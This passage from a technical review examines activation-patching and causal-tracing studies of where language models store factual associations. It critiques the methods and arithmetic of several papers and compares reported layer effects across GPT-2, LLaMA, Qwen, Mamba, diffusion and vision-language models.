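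Two published experiments show what the second check on the list can reveal. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport and appended either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to each. In the patching experiment, Marín replaced the input to one layer in the incorrect run with its value from the correct run and measured how much of the correct token's logit returned. The averages were as follows, with standard deviations across questions:

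| Model | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | −0.01 ± 0.97 | −0.05 ± 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 ± 0.97 | 0.16 ± 0.96 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 1.13 ± 0.80 | 1.01 ± 0.89 |

Marín concludes that no single layer restores the correct token in LLaMA-2 or Mistral, and discards the StableLM results as coming from an invalid patch.

The paper's description of the patch gives the layer but not the token position, though the design still determines the expected result. The two runs differ only in the appended token. Because that token comes last and attention does not carry information to earlier positions, the states at every position in the question are identical in both runs. If the patch covers the appended token, the remaining layers receive the same input as in the correct run, and recovery is 1 at every layer, including the first. If the patch covers only positions in the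 question, it changes nothing and recovery is 0. No choice of position gives an average near 0 with a standard deviation of almost 1.

The LLaMA-2 and Mistral results therefore fail the check too. StableLM's averages are the closest to what a patch at the appended token should produce, but the wide spread of its results shows that something is wrong there as well. Dividing by small total effects doesn't explain the discrepancy, because a complete restoration makes the indirect effect equal to the total effect, so their ratio is 1 however small the total effect is.

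The sample answers in the paper's appendix are longer than one token, for example "Drive. You need the car at the car wash." If the patching runs used such answers, the prompts differed at many positions, and restoring only the last position could have little effect in early layers. Recovery should still approach 1 in the last few layers, because the model makes its prediction from that position. But recovery in LLaMA-2's late layers averaged −0.05, with no sign of such a rise.

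Neither of Marín's two general reasons for rejecting the StableLM curve holds. One is that a patch at the first layer cannot supply the later computation that produces the answer. The patch doesn't have to supply it, because the later layers still run and can compute the answer from the restored state, as they do in the two-token example.

Recovery can legitimately exceed 1 when a component that suppresses the answer stays corrupted. Suppose one component raises the score by 3 in the clean run and another lowers it by 1, while both contribute 0 in the corrupted run. The total effect is 2. Restoring only the helpful component raises the score by 3, a recovery of 1.5. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem for whole mechanisms, which can appear to explain more than 100% of a model's performance if the experimenter leaves out the negative components.

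Marín also found that in StableLM, the code matched saved states to the wrong layers and inserted nearly final states everywhere, which is a good reason to discard the curve. But the LLaMA-2 result is not evidence for or against a localized mechanism, and correcting the code would not make the experiment informative. With one-token answers, a correct patch gives 0 or 1 at every layer in every model. To learn about the layers, one could restore separate block outputs at the appended token, or change a word in the question so that attention has to carry the difference forward.

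### Full recovery at the output layer

In *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning*, Bahador (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from a recovery of 100%. Bahador trained GPT-2 further on 9,958 abstracts about epilepsy and related topics, then gave it questions followed by a correct or an incorrect answer. The score was the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus that of the incorrect answer's tokens. For the question "What is IEDs?", the score was 2.19 with the correct definition in the prompt and 0.97 with a wrong one. Patching the final output layer raised the score from 0.97 to exactly 2.19, and Bahador concludes that knowledge of definitions is localized in that layer's weights.

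The recovery was guaranteed because the score depends only on the logits, which are this layer's output. The layer is the matrix that turns the last 768-number state into 50,257 logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Overwriting the logits with their clean values therefore restores the clean score for any question in any model. Bahador describes the procedure as replacing corrupted weights with clean ones, but both runs use the same weights, so exchanging them would have had no effect.

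The contrast with associative knowledge depends on the same mistake. For a question about what certain brain discharges are associated with, Bahador patched a feed-forward layer, reported 56% recovery, and took this as a sign that such knowledge is distributed. Patching the output layer would have given 100% for this question too. The paper's scores are −0.34 for the corrupted run, 0.43 for the patched run and 0.76 for the clean run, so the recovery is 70%, not the reported 56%.

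Bahador also reports a recovery of 13.6% for a "convolutional" layer and infers that low-level features contribute little. But the corrupted, patched and clean scores were −1.46, −0.09 and 0.13, so the patch recovered 86% of the gap between corrupted and clean, and 13.6% is the share it failed to recover. The layer is also an ordinary weight matrix, which a common implementation of GPT-2 calls "Conv1D", rather than a convolution in the usual sense. With 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, it is the first matrix of a feed-forward block, the same kind of component as in the 56% result.

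Even with correct arithmetic, these experiments would not locate stored knowledge, because the prompts already contain the answers and the model does not have to recall them. The paper also shows only one question for each comparison, and a confidence interval over facts would require many questions.

### Patching a chosen direction

The controls on the checklist are designed for whole states and whole block outputs. Researchers also patch single directions, because a model may represent one property, such as a landmark's city, along one line in a space of thousands of dimensions. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, and $p$ and $p'$ are the projections onto it in the current and the other run, the patched activation is

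$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (p' - p)\,v$$

Patching along $v$ leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the model's answer even if the model does not use $v$ to produce it.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. For an input $x$, its three hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output, and the second, which could, is always 0, so only the third does the copying. Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from a run with input 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch produces the same output as the run with input 5 without changing the third unit, because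 it uses the variation in the first unit to switch on the second.

Replacing the first two units completely gives a different result. In the run with input 5 their values are 5 and 0, so the hidden units become $(5, 0, 1)$ and the output stays at 1. The second unit stays at 0 because a complete replacement can insert only values from a real run, and that unit is 0 in every real run.

Feed-forward blocks have many dimensions that can contribute to this effect. In GPT-2 small, the second matrix of a block maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues searched layer 8's block for a direction that would make the model pick the wrong name in the sentence about John and Mary. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. The reduction was only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the matrix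 maps to zero. Replacing the block's whole activation vector increased the logit difference by 8%.

They found the same pattern with facts. Some directions made the model answer "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower, but the effect vanished when they removed the cancelled part, and it was negligible when they patched the whole activation. On the name task, they even found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

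Testing on new prompts does not expose the illusion. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found still worked on names, objects, places and sentence templates that they had not used in the search. A better check is to remove the part of the direction that later computation cannot read, then measure the effect again. When they removed the part that the name movers cannot read from a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, the reduction in the logit difference fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

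Whole-state tests are less exposed to this problem because the experimenter doesn't choose a direction, and the model itself produced the restored vector. A residual-stream state also contains everything the model has computed so far at that position, so no earlier component can bypass the patch at the same token. Some risk remains because a restored run combines a clean state at one token with corrupted states at the others, a combination the model may never encounter in ordinary text.

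## Which layers have been reported as dominant

Researchers have run versions of the layer-by-layer test on several dozen models. In most of the language models, patching has large effects in two regions, the early or middle layers at the last subject token and the later layers at the last prompt token. The studies differ on how narrow the subject-token region is, and on whether feed-forward blocks or attention matter more there.

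### GPT-2 XL and its relatives

In GPT-2 XL, restoring a single state at the last subject token has the largest effect when the state is taken after layer 15, about a third of the way through the model's 48 layers. In Meng and colleagues' main experiment, restoring this state raised the average probability of the correct answer by 8.7 points, from 8.47% to about 17.2%, which recovered about 0.47 of the probability lost to corruption. As expected, restoring states in the last layers at the last prompt token also has a strong effect.

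A gain of 8.7 points would bring the probability to about 17.2%, but the paper's appendix gives an average of 15.0% for whole states at the best layer, a gain of 6.5 points and a recovery of 0.35. The appendix also gives 15.0% for the best window of ten feed-forward outputs, which agrees with the 6.6-point gain in the main text. The 15.0% for whole states may therefore be a copying mistake. Without a correction, it is safest to put the peak recovery in GPT-2 XL between 0.35 and 0.47.

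Layer 15 is probably not the best layer for many facts, since choosing the layer separately for each fact raises the average to 19.5%. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle feed-forward blocks could store a given fact equally well.

The last subject token is decisive for some facts but not others. For NTFS, a file system whose name is tokenized letter by letter, the feed-forward outputs at the final letter restore the name of its developer, Microsoft. But the model's answer that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo does not depend on "Electric", presumably because "Mitsubishi" is enough to suggest Tokyo. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the model seems to rely mainly on the word "Madame". In another case, the model predicted with low confidence that a person played the piano. No group of feed-forward outputs within the person's name was decisive,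 and the prediction seemed to come from the word "performing" in the prompt. The filter for known facts evidently lets through some lucky guesses, which add noise to the average curve.

Meng and colleagues also traced GPT-2 Medium (24 layers), GPT-2 Large (36), GPT-J (28) and GPT-NeoX (44). For GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, they reused the GPT-2 XL prompts, dropped those where the larger model named a different object, and adjusted the noise to the size of each model's embeddings. All four models have large effects at the last subject token, with a large contribution from feed-forward blocks, but the layer with the largest effect differs between models.

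Attention has an early effect at the last subject token in both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. Meng and colleagues suggest that a model with fewer layers has to process the subject's name within a layer or two, which would concentrate the effect of attention in those layers. This explanation is plausible for GPT-J but less so for GPT-NeoX, which has only four fewer layers than GPT-2 XL.

### Early attention in Qwen models

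Choe and colleagues extended the test to 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. For each model they took 100 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly, added noise to the subject, and restored attention and feed-forward outputs layer by layer. In the GPT and LLaMA models, the early feed-forward blocks had the largest effects at the last subject token. Early attention had notably large effects in Qwen2.5 1.5B and in a DeepSeek model of the same size, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen-based models store facts in early attention layers.

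To measure how strongly the effects concentrate in a few layers, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|e_i - e_j|}{2L\sum_i e_i}$$

$e_i$ is the normalised average indirect effect of layer $i$, and $L$ is the number of layers. The coefficient is 0 if every layer has the same effect and $(L-1)/L$ if only one layer has any effect. In the two Qwen-based models, the effect of attention was highly concentrated in the fourth layer, while in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B the effects of both kinds of block were spread more evenly across layers.

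The coefficient measures how unevenly an effect is spread across layers, so attention can have a high coefficient even if its effect is small. If attention had an effect of 0.01 in one layer and none elsewhere, its coefficient would be close to 1, while feed-forward blocks with an effect of 0.2 in every layer would have a coefficient of 0.

Severing did not confirm the role of early attention. The table gives the share of the indirect effect that disappeared in each model:

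| Model | Attention severed | Feed-forward blocks severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, the Qwen-based models depend on feed-forward blocks about as much as the LLaMA model does. Choe and colleagues attribute the low figures for attention to information flowing through other layers when one is blocked. A simpler explanation is that severing has the same limit here as in GPT-J, because attention at the subject can draw only on damaged tokens.

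They then used knockout, which sets outputs to zero instead of freezing them at corrupted values. They zeroed five adjacent attention or feed-forward outputs at the last subject token and took the model's 50 most likely tokens. They measured the share of these tokens that were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Knocking out early feed-forward blocks lowered this share substantially in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. In the two Qwen-based models, knocking out early attention also lowered it substantially.

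The knockout result supports the claim that Qwen models need early attention, but they would also need it if it served to combine the tokens of the subject's name. Choe and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the restorations with 100 one-token subjects, which need no combining. Early attention still stood out in the Qwen-based models, but this does not show that attention stores the facts. Attention at a one-token subject can attend to that token itself, so restoring the clean attention output may simply bring the uncorrupted name back into the corrupted run.

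Some models also differ from the rest of their family. Early attention also contributes in GPT-2 Large. In Llama 3.2 3B, restoration indicated feed-forward blocks while knockout indicated early attention, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues describe both attention and feed-forward blocks as contributing in the Qwen family as a whole, a weaker claim than their conclusion about storage in attention.

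Choe and colleagues found no simple cause for the difference between model families. GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Llama 3.2 3B have few layers but no clear attention effect under restoration, which counts against the explanation that Meng and colleagues gave for GPT-J. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B have feed-forward blocks of similar width and the same type of attention, yet Choe and colleagues put them in different groups. The DeepSeek models mostly resemble the models they were built from, so the pattern probably arose before DeepSeek's additional training.

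*The Quantum Sieve Tracer* (Pan, 2026) names a single "Knowledge Hub" layer in two of the same models, layer 9 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B and layer 7 of 28 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B. Pan's rule selects the layer with either the steepest rise or the highest recovery. The steepest rise is a poor guide, because in the two-token example it would select layer 1, before any block has retrieved an attribute. When Pan disabled selected attention heads in layer 9 of the Llama model, the probability of the right answer rose from 2.7% to 3.4%. Pan concludes that these heads suppress interference. But both probabilities are very low, so the experiment is weak evidence about where the model recalls facts.

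### Multilingual and mixture-of-experts models

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that early feed-forward blocks at the last subject token matter in multilingual models too. In mT5, which reads the prompt with a separate encoder, this region covers all the encoder layers, so the test does not single out any depth. At the last prompt token, feed-forward blocks and attention both matter, whereas attention dominates there in English models.

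*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) traced facts about countries and their cities in Aya-23 35B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Gemma 2 27B. The effects appeared in similar layers across prompt languages, with one region in the middle layers at the subject and another in later layers. The paper suggests that the middle layers identify the subject and the model recalls the attribute only in the later region, whereas Meng and colleagues place recall in the earlier region. The curves alone cannot settle where recall happens, because restoring the subject's state works equally well before and after a lookup.

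Lu and colleagues restored feed-forward outputs only at the last prompt token, so their results concern the later region. They used 128 facts to choose a layer and tested it on 128 others. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 of 48 was best on both sets and raised the logit difference by 0.90 on the second, roughly 16% of the average total effect. In Mixtral 8x7B, they chose layer 19 of 32, which raised the logit difference by 0.46, but layer 21 did slightly better on the second set, with 0.50. They therefore describe a band of middle layers rather than a single layer.

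Lu and colleagues also divided these effects among the experts. One expert accounts for 51% of the effect of Qwen3's layer 44. Patching in its contribution from the same fact raised the logit difference by 0.46, while patching in its contribution from a different fact lowered it by 0.03, so the effect is specific to the fact. In Mixtral's layer 19, the expert they selected did worse than the other active experts. The pair of experts that the model used for the prompt did better than other pairs, so the effect comes from the combination.

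### Mamba and masked diffusion models

Sen Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mamba-2.8b, a 64-layer recurrent model, when they restored one state at a time for 400 facts. Restoring the last subject token had strong effects up to layer 46 and almost none after that, while recovery at the last prompt token jumped to 1 after layer 46. This sharp change marks where information about the subject reaches the last prompt token, but the lookup could happen many layers earlier.

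The transition is sharper in Mamba than in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. In Pythia, feed-forward outputs have an effect at the last subject token but not at the last prompt token. No component of Mamba shows this pattern. Its gating pathway has more effect at the subject than at the end of the prompt, but the effect is very weak. The test therefore shows a similar division by depth in both models, but it does not identify which part of Mamba performs the function of Pythia's feed-forward blocks.

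*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares two masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens, with similar left-to-right models. It pairs LLaDA-8B with Llama 3 8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5 7B, which supplied Dream's initial weights. For LLaDA and Dream, it adds eight mask tokens after the prompt and scores the answer at the first one. In all four models, the main effect is at the last subject token in the early to middle layers, and most of it comes from feed-forward blocks. Early attention also contributes in Qwen and Dream. This is consistent with what Choe and colleagues saw in Qwen models, except that here attention contributes less than the feed-forward blocks.

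The effect at the subject is much weaker in the diffusion models. The study split each model's facts into thirds by the clean probability of the right answer, and found these peak recoveries at the last subject token:

| Model | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| LLaDA-8B | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Dream-7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

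These figures are averages of the recovery for each fact, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.47 for GPT-2 XL, which is a ratio of two averages.

A difference in confidence does not explain the gap. Among facts with a clean probability between 0.4 and 0.5, peak recovery was 0.78 in Llama but 0.14 in LLaDA, and 0.77 in Qwen but 0.35 in Dream. The study concludes that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. Two-way attention may also lower the peak, because the restored last subject token continues to take in damaged information from the words after it, which cannot happen in a left-to-right model.

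The peak's location is better supported than the explanation for why the peak is weaker. The study also zeroed feed-forward outputs in windows of ten layers and estimated their importance from gradients. Both methods ranked the layers of LLaDA and Dream in nearly the same order as restoration, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. Guo and colleagues also saw a second, later peak in LLaDA, but dismissed it as an artefact.

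### Vision-language models

Many vision-language models feed the output of an image encoder into an existing language model. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) studied whether such a model recalls facts about a pictured landmark in the same layers that its language model uses when it reads the landmark's name. They used attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate of activation patching, on 100 correctly answered questions per model. They added noise to the name for the language models and to the image for the vision-language models.

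In the language models, patching had large effects in the early layers at the name and in the middle to late layers at the end of the prompt. With images, three LLaVA models showed large effects only in the later region, while Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B showed them in both. The LLaVA models were also worse at answering the questions. When Venhoff and colleagues counted only cases where the model had correctly identified what the image showed, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 19% of the questions correctly, compared with 30% for its language model. Gemma 3 12B answered 40% correctly, whether the input was an image or text.

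The proposed explanation is that the LLaVA models recognise the landmark too late for the early feed-forward blocks to use it. Probes trained to identify the object in an image did poorly on the early layers of these models and improved sharply between the middle and late layers. In Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL, the probes did well throughout.

To test the early blocks, Venhoff and colleagues saved feed-forward outputs from the language model as it read the landmark's name and inserted them into early layers of the LLaVA models. For each LLaVA model, they used 100 questions that the language model had answered correctly and the LLaVA model had not. The inserted outputs corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when inserted at random positions. This comparison favours the chosen positions, because the researchers looked for positions where the outputs would push the model towards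 the language model's answer, which was correct for every question. The outputs may also have supplied the landmark's name along with facts about it, so the result does not separate recognition from recall.

*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) had found the important feed-forward blocks in layers 4 to 7 of a LLaMA model and in the first four layers of LLaVA. It traced LLaMA on the known facts collected by Meng and colleagues, and LLaVA on versions of the same questions that included images. The disagreement with the later study may come from the questions or the method. Attribution patching can overlook important blocks, so the absence of an early region in the later study needs to be confirmed by actually restoring activations.

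### A single layer in a text encoder

The closest result to a single dominant layer comes from image generation, and that layer is not in the middle. Stable Diffusion uses a text encoder, CLIP, to turn a caption into vectors, which a second network, the UNet, uses to turn random noise into an image. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) added noise to the embedding of the word that specified an object, style, colour or action. They then restored one layer at a time and used an automatic score to measure how well the image matched the caption.

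In the text encoder, which has 12 blocks, only the first self-attention layer at the last subject token restored a matching image, and this was true for all four kinds of attribute. This result depends on a threshold, and layers below it may still have some effect. Basu and colleagues set the threshold for the main experiment by asking people to judge restored images for ten captions per attribute, then taking the lowest average score among the layers that passed.

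The first attention layer might also do so well simply because it takes the embeddings directly as input, so its clean output can restore the undamaged word before any later layer has processed the caption. The caption also already names the object, so the encoder does not have to retrieve an answer the way a language model has to retrieve "Seattle". This test therefore does not show that the system's knowledge of what Van Gogh's style looks like comes from the encoder's first layer.

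The effects were spread over many of the UNet's 70 layers, and the layers involved differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions.

Researchers did not find a single dominant layer in the text encoder of every later model. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found one in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but not in SD-XL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 encoder. They conclude that the pattern arises only when a model uses a single CLIP encoder by itself. They tested only a few models, so other differences between the models could also explain the result.

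The same researchers then gave a changed caption to a few adjacent UNet layers that receive the text and kept the original caption for the others. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the caption for two adjacent layers was enough to change an object or a fact in the image, although restoration had shown effects spread across the UNet. Whether a network seems to have a few dominant layers can therefore depend on the intervention. In DeepFloyd, the important layers also depended on the prompt, starting at layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the US president.

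### Answers that are in the prompt

A middle layer can also dominate when the model does not have to recall anything. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters on 15 tasks, most of which have the answer in the prompt. In one task, the prompt contains a story set in Valencia, followed by a question about the name of the city or the main character. They ran a model on two prompts with different stories and questions, and copied the state at the last prompt token from one run to the other.

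In Pythia-2.8b, copying a state from before layer 13 left the answer unchanged, and copying one from after layer 27 usually brought over the complete answer from the other prompt. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the other prompt's question using the story in its own prompt, so the copied state carried the question but not yet the answer. For example, when the model's own prompt asked for the character and the copied state came from a prompt that asked for the city, the model named the city in its own story. The same effect appeared in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was at least 70% accurate.

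When a test of stored facts damages only the subject, the question is intact in both runs, so restoring it contributes nothing to recovery. Variengien and Winsor also changed the question, so they could detect the layers that carry it. Their measure has to peak somewhere between the first and last layers, because copying an early state leaves the question unchanged and copying a late one also copies the finished answer.

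Two of the 15 tasks ask for stored facts, such as the continent on which Muhammad Ali lived. In these tasks, the subject takes the place of the story. A middle-layer state patched into another prompt still carries the question, and the later layers apply that question to the new prompt's subject. This agrees with earlier work by Geva and colleagues, who found that information about the relation reaches the last prompt token before the model extracts the attribute from the subject. Retrieval therefore looks similar at the last prompt token whether the fact is stored in the model or given in the prompt.

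The patching effect in Llama 2 70B has an unusually narrow peak. It was strongest between layers 39 and 43 of 80 for every task, and at layer 42 for factual recall, translation and the completion of repeated patterns. Variengien and Winsor could not determine whether the model's size or its architecture caused this. Because the peak is in the same place for tasks that need no stored facts, it is not evidence that layer 42 stores facts.

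### The findings side by side

The studies share no measure of sharpness, so the last column describes each result in its study's own terms. The table leaves out Marín's null result for LLaMA-2 13B, which is impossible under the experiment's design. It also leaves out the work of Hochman and colleagues, who describe retrieval in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B as redundant, distributed and non-contiguous.

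| Study | Model | Layers | Restored or copied part | Location of the largest effect | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 48 | single states | layer 15, last subject token | broad; peak recovery 0.35 to 0.47, best layer varies by fact |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX | 28, 44 | states and windows of block outputs | last subject token, with a clear early attention effect | concentrated at one token; peak layer differs by model |
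| Choe and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B | 48, 16 | block outputs | early feed-forward blocks, last subject token | fairly even across layers |
| Choe and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | block outputs | attention in the fourth layer, last subject token | concentrated, but not confirmed by severing |
| Pan | Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 16, 28 | layer activations | layers 9 and 7 | one layer each, from a rule that accepts the steepest rise |
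| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | feed-forward outputs | layer 44, last prompt token | best on both sets of facts; recovery about 0.16 |
| Lu and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | feed-forward outputs | around layers 19 to 21, last prompt token | a band of layers |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Mamba-2.8b | 64 | single states | early to middle layers at the last subject token; after layer 46 at the last prompt token | broad, with an abrupt end |
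| *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* | LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B | 32, 28 | states and windows of block outputs | early to middle layers, last subject token | weaker and more diffuse than in the matched left-to-right models |
| Venhoff and colleagues | three LLaVA models | 32 or 40 | block outputs, estimated from gradients | middle to late layers, end of the prompt | no early region with images |
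| Basu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion's text encoder | 12 | single block outputs | first self-attention layer, last subject token | one layer above the threshold |
| Variengien and Winsor | Llama 2 70B | 80 | single states | layers 39 to 43, last prompt token | narrow, but carries the question |

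## Whether a peak means that one layer holds the fact

The claim that one layer holds a fact could mean that the model uses the same layer for every fact, or that it keeps each fact in one layer, which can differ between facts. An averaged restoration curve can peak in either case, and it can also peak when the model builds each answer across several layers.

### The localized-storage hypothesis

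Meng and colleagues propose that each feed-forward block in the middle layers receives a representation of the subject at the subject's last token and outputs properties of the subject that the model memorised in training. These outputs add up over the middle layers, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues assign facts to a type of block, a range of layers and a token position, but not to a single layer. They cite an earlier finding that changing the order of a transformer's layers affects its behaviour little, and infer that no layer in the middle range has a special role. If any middle block could store a given fact, as they conjecture, then which block stores it would depend largely on chance during training, and two similar facts might be stored in different blocks.

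A feed-forward block is at least suited to the job. Its second matrix can work as a memory that returns a stored vector, the value, when it receives a matching input, the key. If the keys $k_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the matrix

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

gives $Wk_j = v_j$ for every stored pair. Given a key for the Space Needle, it could return a vector that favours "Seattle". Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, extend this idea to a whole feed-forward block, with a formula that stores $F$ facts in a number of parameters proportional to $F\log F$ and needs no training. Their construction shows that one block can hold many facts, but they leave open how trained language models store them.

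The hypothesis also fits the window and severing results from GPT-2 XL, but both of those concern groups of layers.

### Where individual facts peak in GPT-J

Suppose that restoring the feed-forward blocks of layers 5, 6 and 7 separately gives average recoveries of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. These averages could come from a model in which each fact depends on a single block, with 30% of the facts in layer 5, 40% in layer 6 and 30% in layer 7. They could also come from a model in which every fact draws on all three blocks in those proportions. The average peaks at layer 6 in both cases, even though layer 6 contributes nothing to 60% of the facts in the first model. Distinguishing the two models requires recovery curves for individual facts.

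Hase and colleagues found that, for 652 facts GPT-J reproduces correctly, many of the individual peaks were outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target. Some were in layers 1 to 3, and others in layers 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues number layers from 1, so their layers 4 to 9 are the six that Meng and colleagues chose for MEMIT and numbered 3 to 8. If the peaks correctly show where facts are stored, neither a single layer nor a narrow band of layers holds all of GPT-J's facts.

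Some of the scatter may come from the method. Hase and colleagues restored windows of five feed-forward outputs, so if a fact depended on one block, noise could put its peak up to two layers away. This could move a peak from layer 4 to layer 2, but not to layer 16.

Each fact's curve shows the highest effect at any token in each layer, which could explain larger shifts in the peak. A peak in layers 16 to 20 may therefore come from the last prompt token, where a late block is processing information that attention has already delivered, rather than from a late lookup at the subject. Separate curves for the last subject token would show how much scatter remains. That scatter would be evidence only against all facts sharing a layer, since each fact could still have its own.

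### Three stages of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed facts from the subject to the answer in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 correctly completed CounterFact prompts for each. They describe recall as a sequence:

1. Early feed-forward blocks enrich the state at the last subject token with many of the subject's attributes.
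2. Attention brings the relation to the last prompt token.
3. Attention at the last prompt token uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject.

Geva and colleagues measured enrichment by converting the state at the last subject token into scores for every token in the vocabulary. They then applied the Wikipedia measure that Choe and colleagues later used on Qwen models. The share of subject-related tokens among the top 50 rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For Iron Man, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Zeroing the feed-forward outputs of ten consecutive early layers reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs instead reduced it by less than 30%.

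To find the order of the other two stages, they blocked the last prompt token from attending to other words, nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%.

The enrichment results support Meng and colleagues on the role of feed-forward blocks, although Geva and colleagues find enrichment in lower layers as well as middle ones. The extraction results fit the hypothesis less well. If attention only copied a finished answer, the answer should already rank high in the subject's state. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention output at the last prompt token had the answer as its top token for 68.2% of the prompts. Yet the answer's average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000 out of roughly 50,000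 tokens, so attention had promoted it over hundreds of other candidates.

Some of the information needed to extract the answer from the subject's state may be in the weights of the attention heads. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights map one of the subject's tokens to the answer. GPT-2 XL had 150 such heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, well above the restoration peak at layer 15. The test does not prove that the model used the mapping, because it applies each head's weights to plain token embeddings. In the model, the head receives states that earlier layers have changed. But restoring a state at the subject could bring back "Seattle" even if a later attention head supplied part of the association, and the curve would not show that head's contribution.

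The model may also read the subject from positions other than the last subject token. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), which explains recall as a sum of separate contributions, tested for indirect routes by blocking attention to the subject from all but the last of the words that express the relation. The contributions from those words changed, which suggests that some information about the subject normally reaches them first. The direction of the change varied. For one attention head, blocking the route moved the correct sport up one place in the ranking for Michael Jordan and down two places for Mike Trout.

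### Finding the layers that a fact needs

If recall has several stages, one natural test is to remove layers from the processing of the subject until the model can no longer answer. Hochman and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each model. They kept only prompts that the model completes correctly with a one-token answer. They define success as the right answer remaining the model's top prediction, so they do not measure recovery.

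Their method uses two interventions, locking and isolating, which act on all of the subject's tokens together. Locking stops the subject's representation from changing after a chosen layer. The experimenter runs the intact prompt and copies the subject's states after layer $\ell$ into every later layer:

$$h_{\text{subject}}^{(\ell+k)} \leftarrow h_{\text{subject}}^{(\ell)} \qquad \text{for all } k>0$$

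Later tokens can still attend to the subject, but its representation stays the same from layer $\ell$ onwards. The earliest sufficient layer is the lowest $\ell$ at which the model still answers correctly.

Isolating tests a proposed set of layers, called a path. The first layer in the path receives the subject's clean embeddings, and each later one receives the output of the path layer before it. In the skipped layers, the experimenter replaces the subject's states with those from a run with a different subject. In the prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, a skipped layer contains the states for Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German", it did not need that layer to process Merkel's name, and later words did not need to read her name from that layer.

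The search for a path works as follows:

1. Lock the subject after each layer in turn to find the earliest sufficient layer.
2. Feed the clean embeddings directly into a later layer, skipping everything below it. Choose the highest layer, up to the earliest sufficient one, for which the model still answers correctly.
3. Feed that layer's output into the highest later layer that passes the same test.
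4. Repeat until the path reaches the earliest sufficient layer, or until locking the subject after the path's last layer already gives the right answer.

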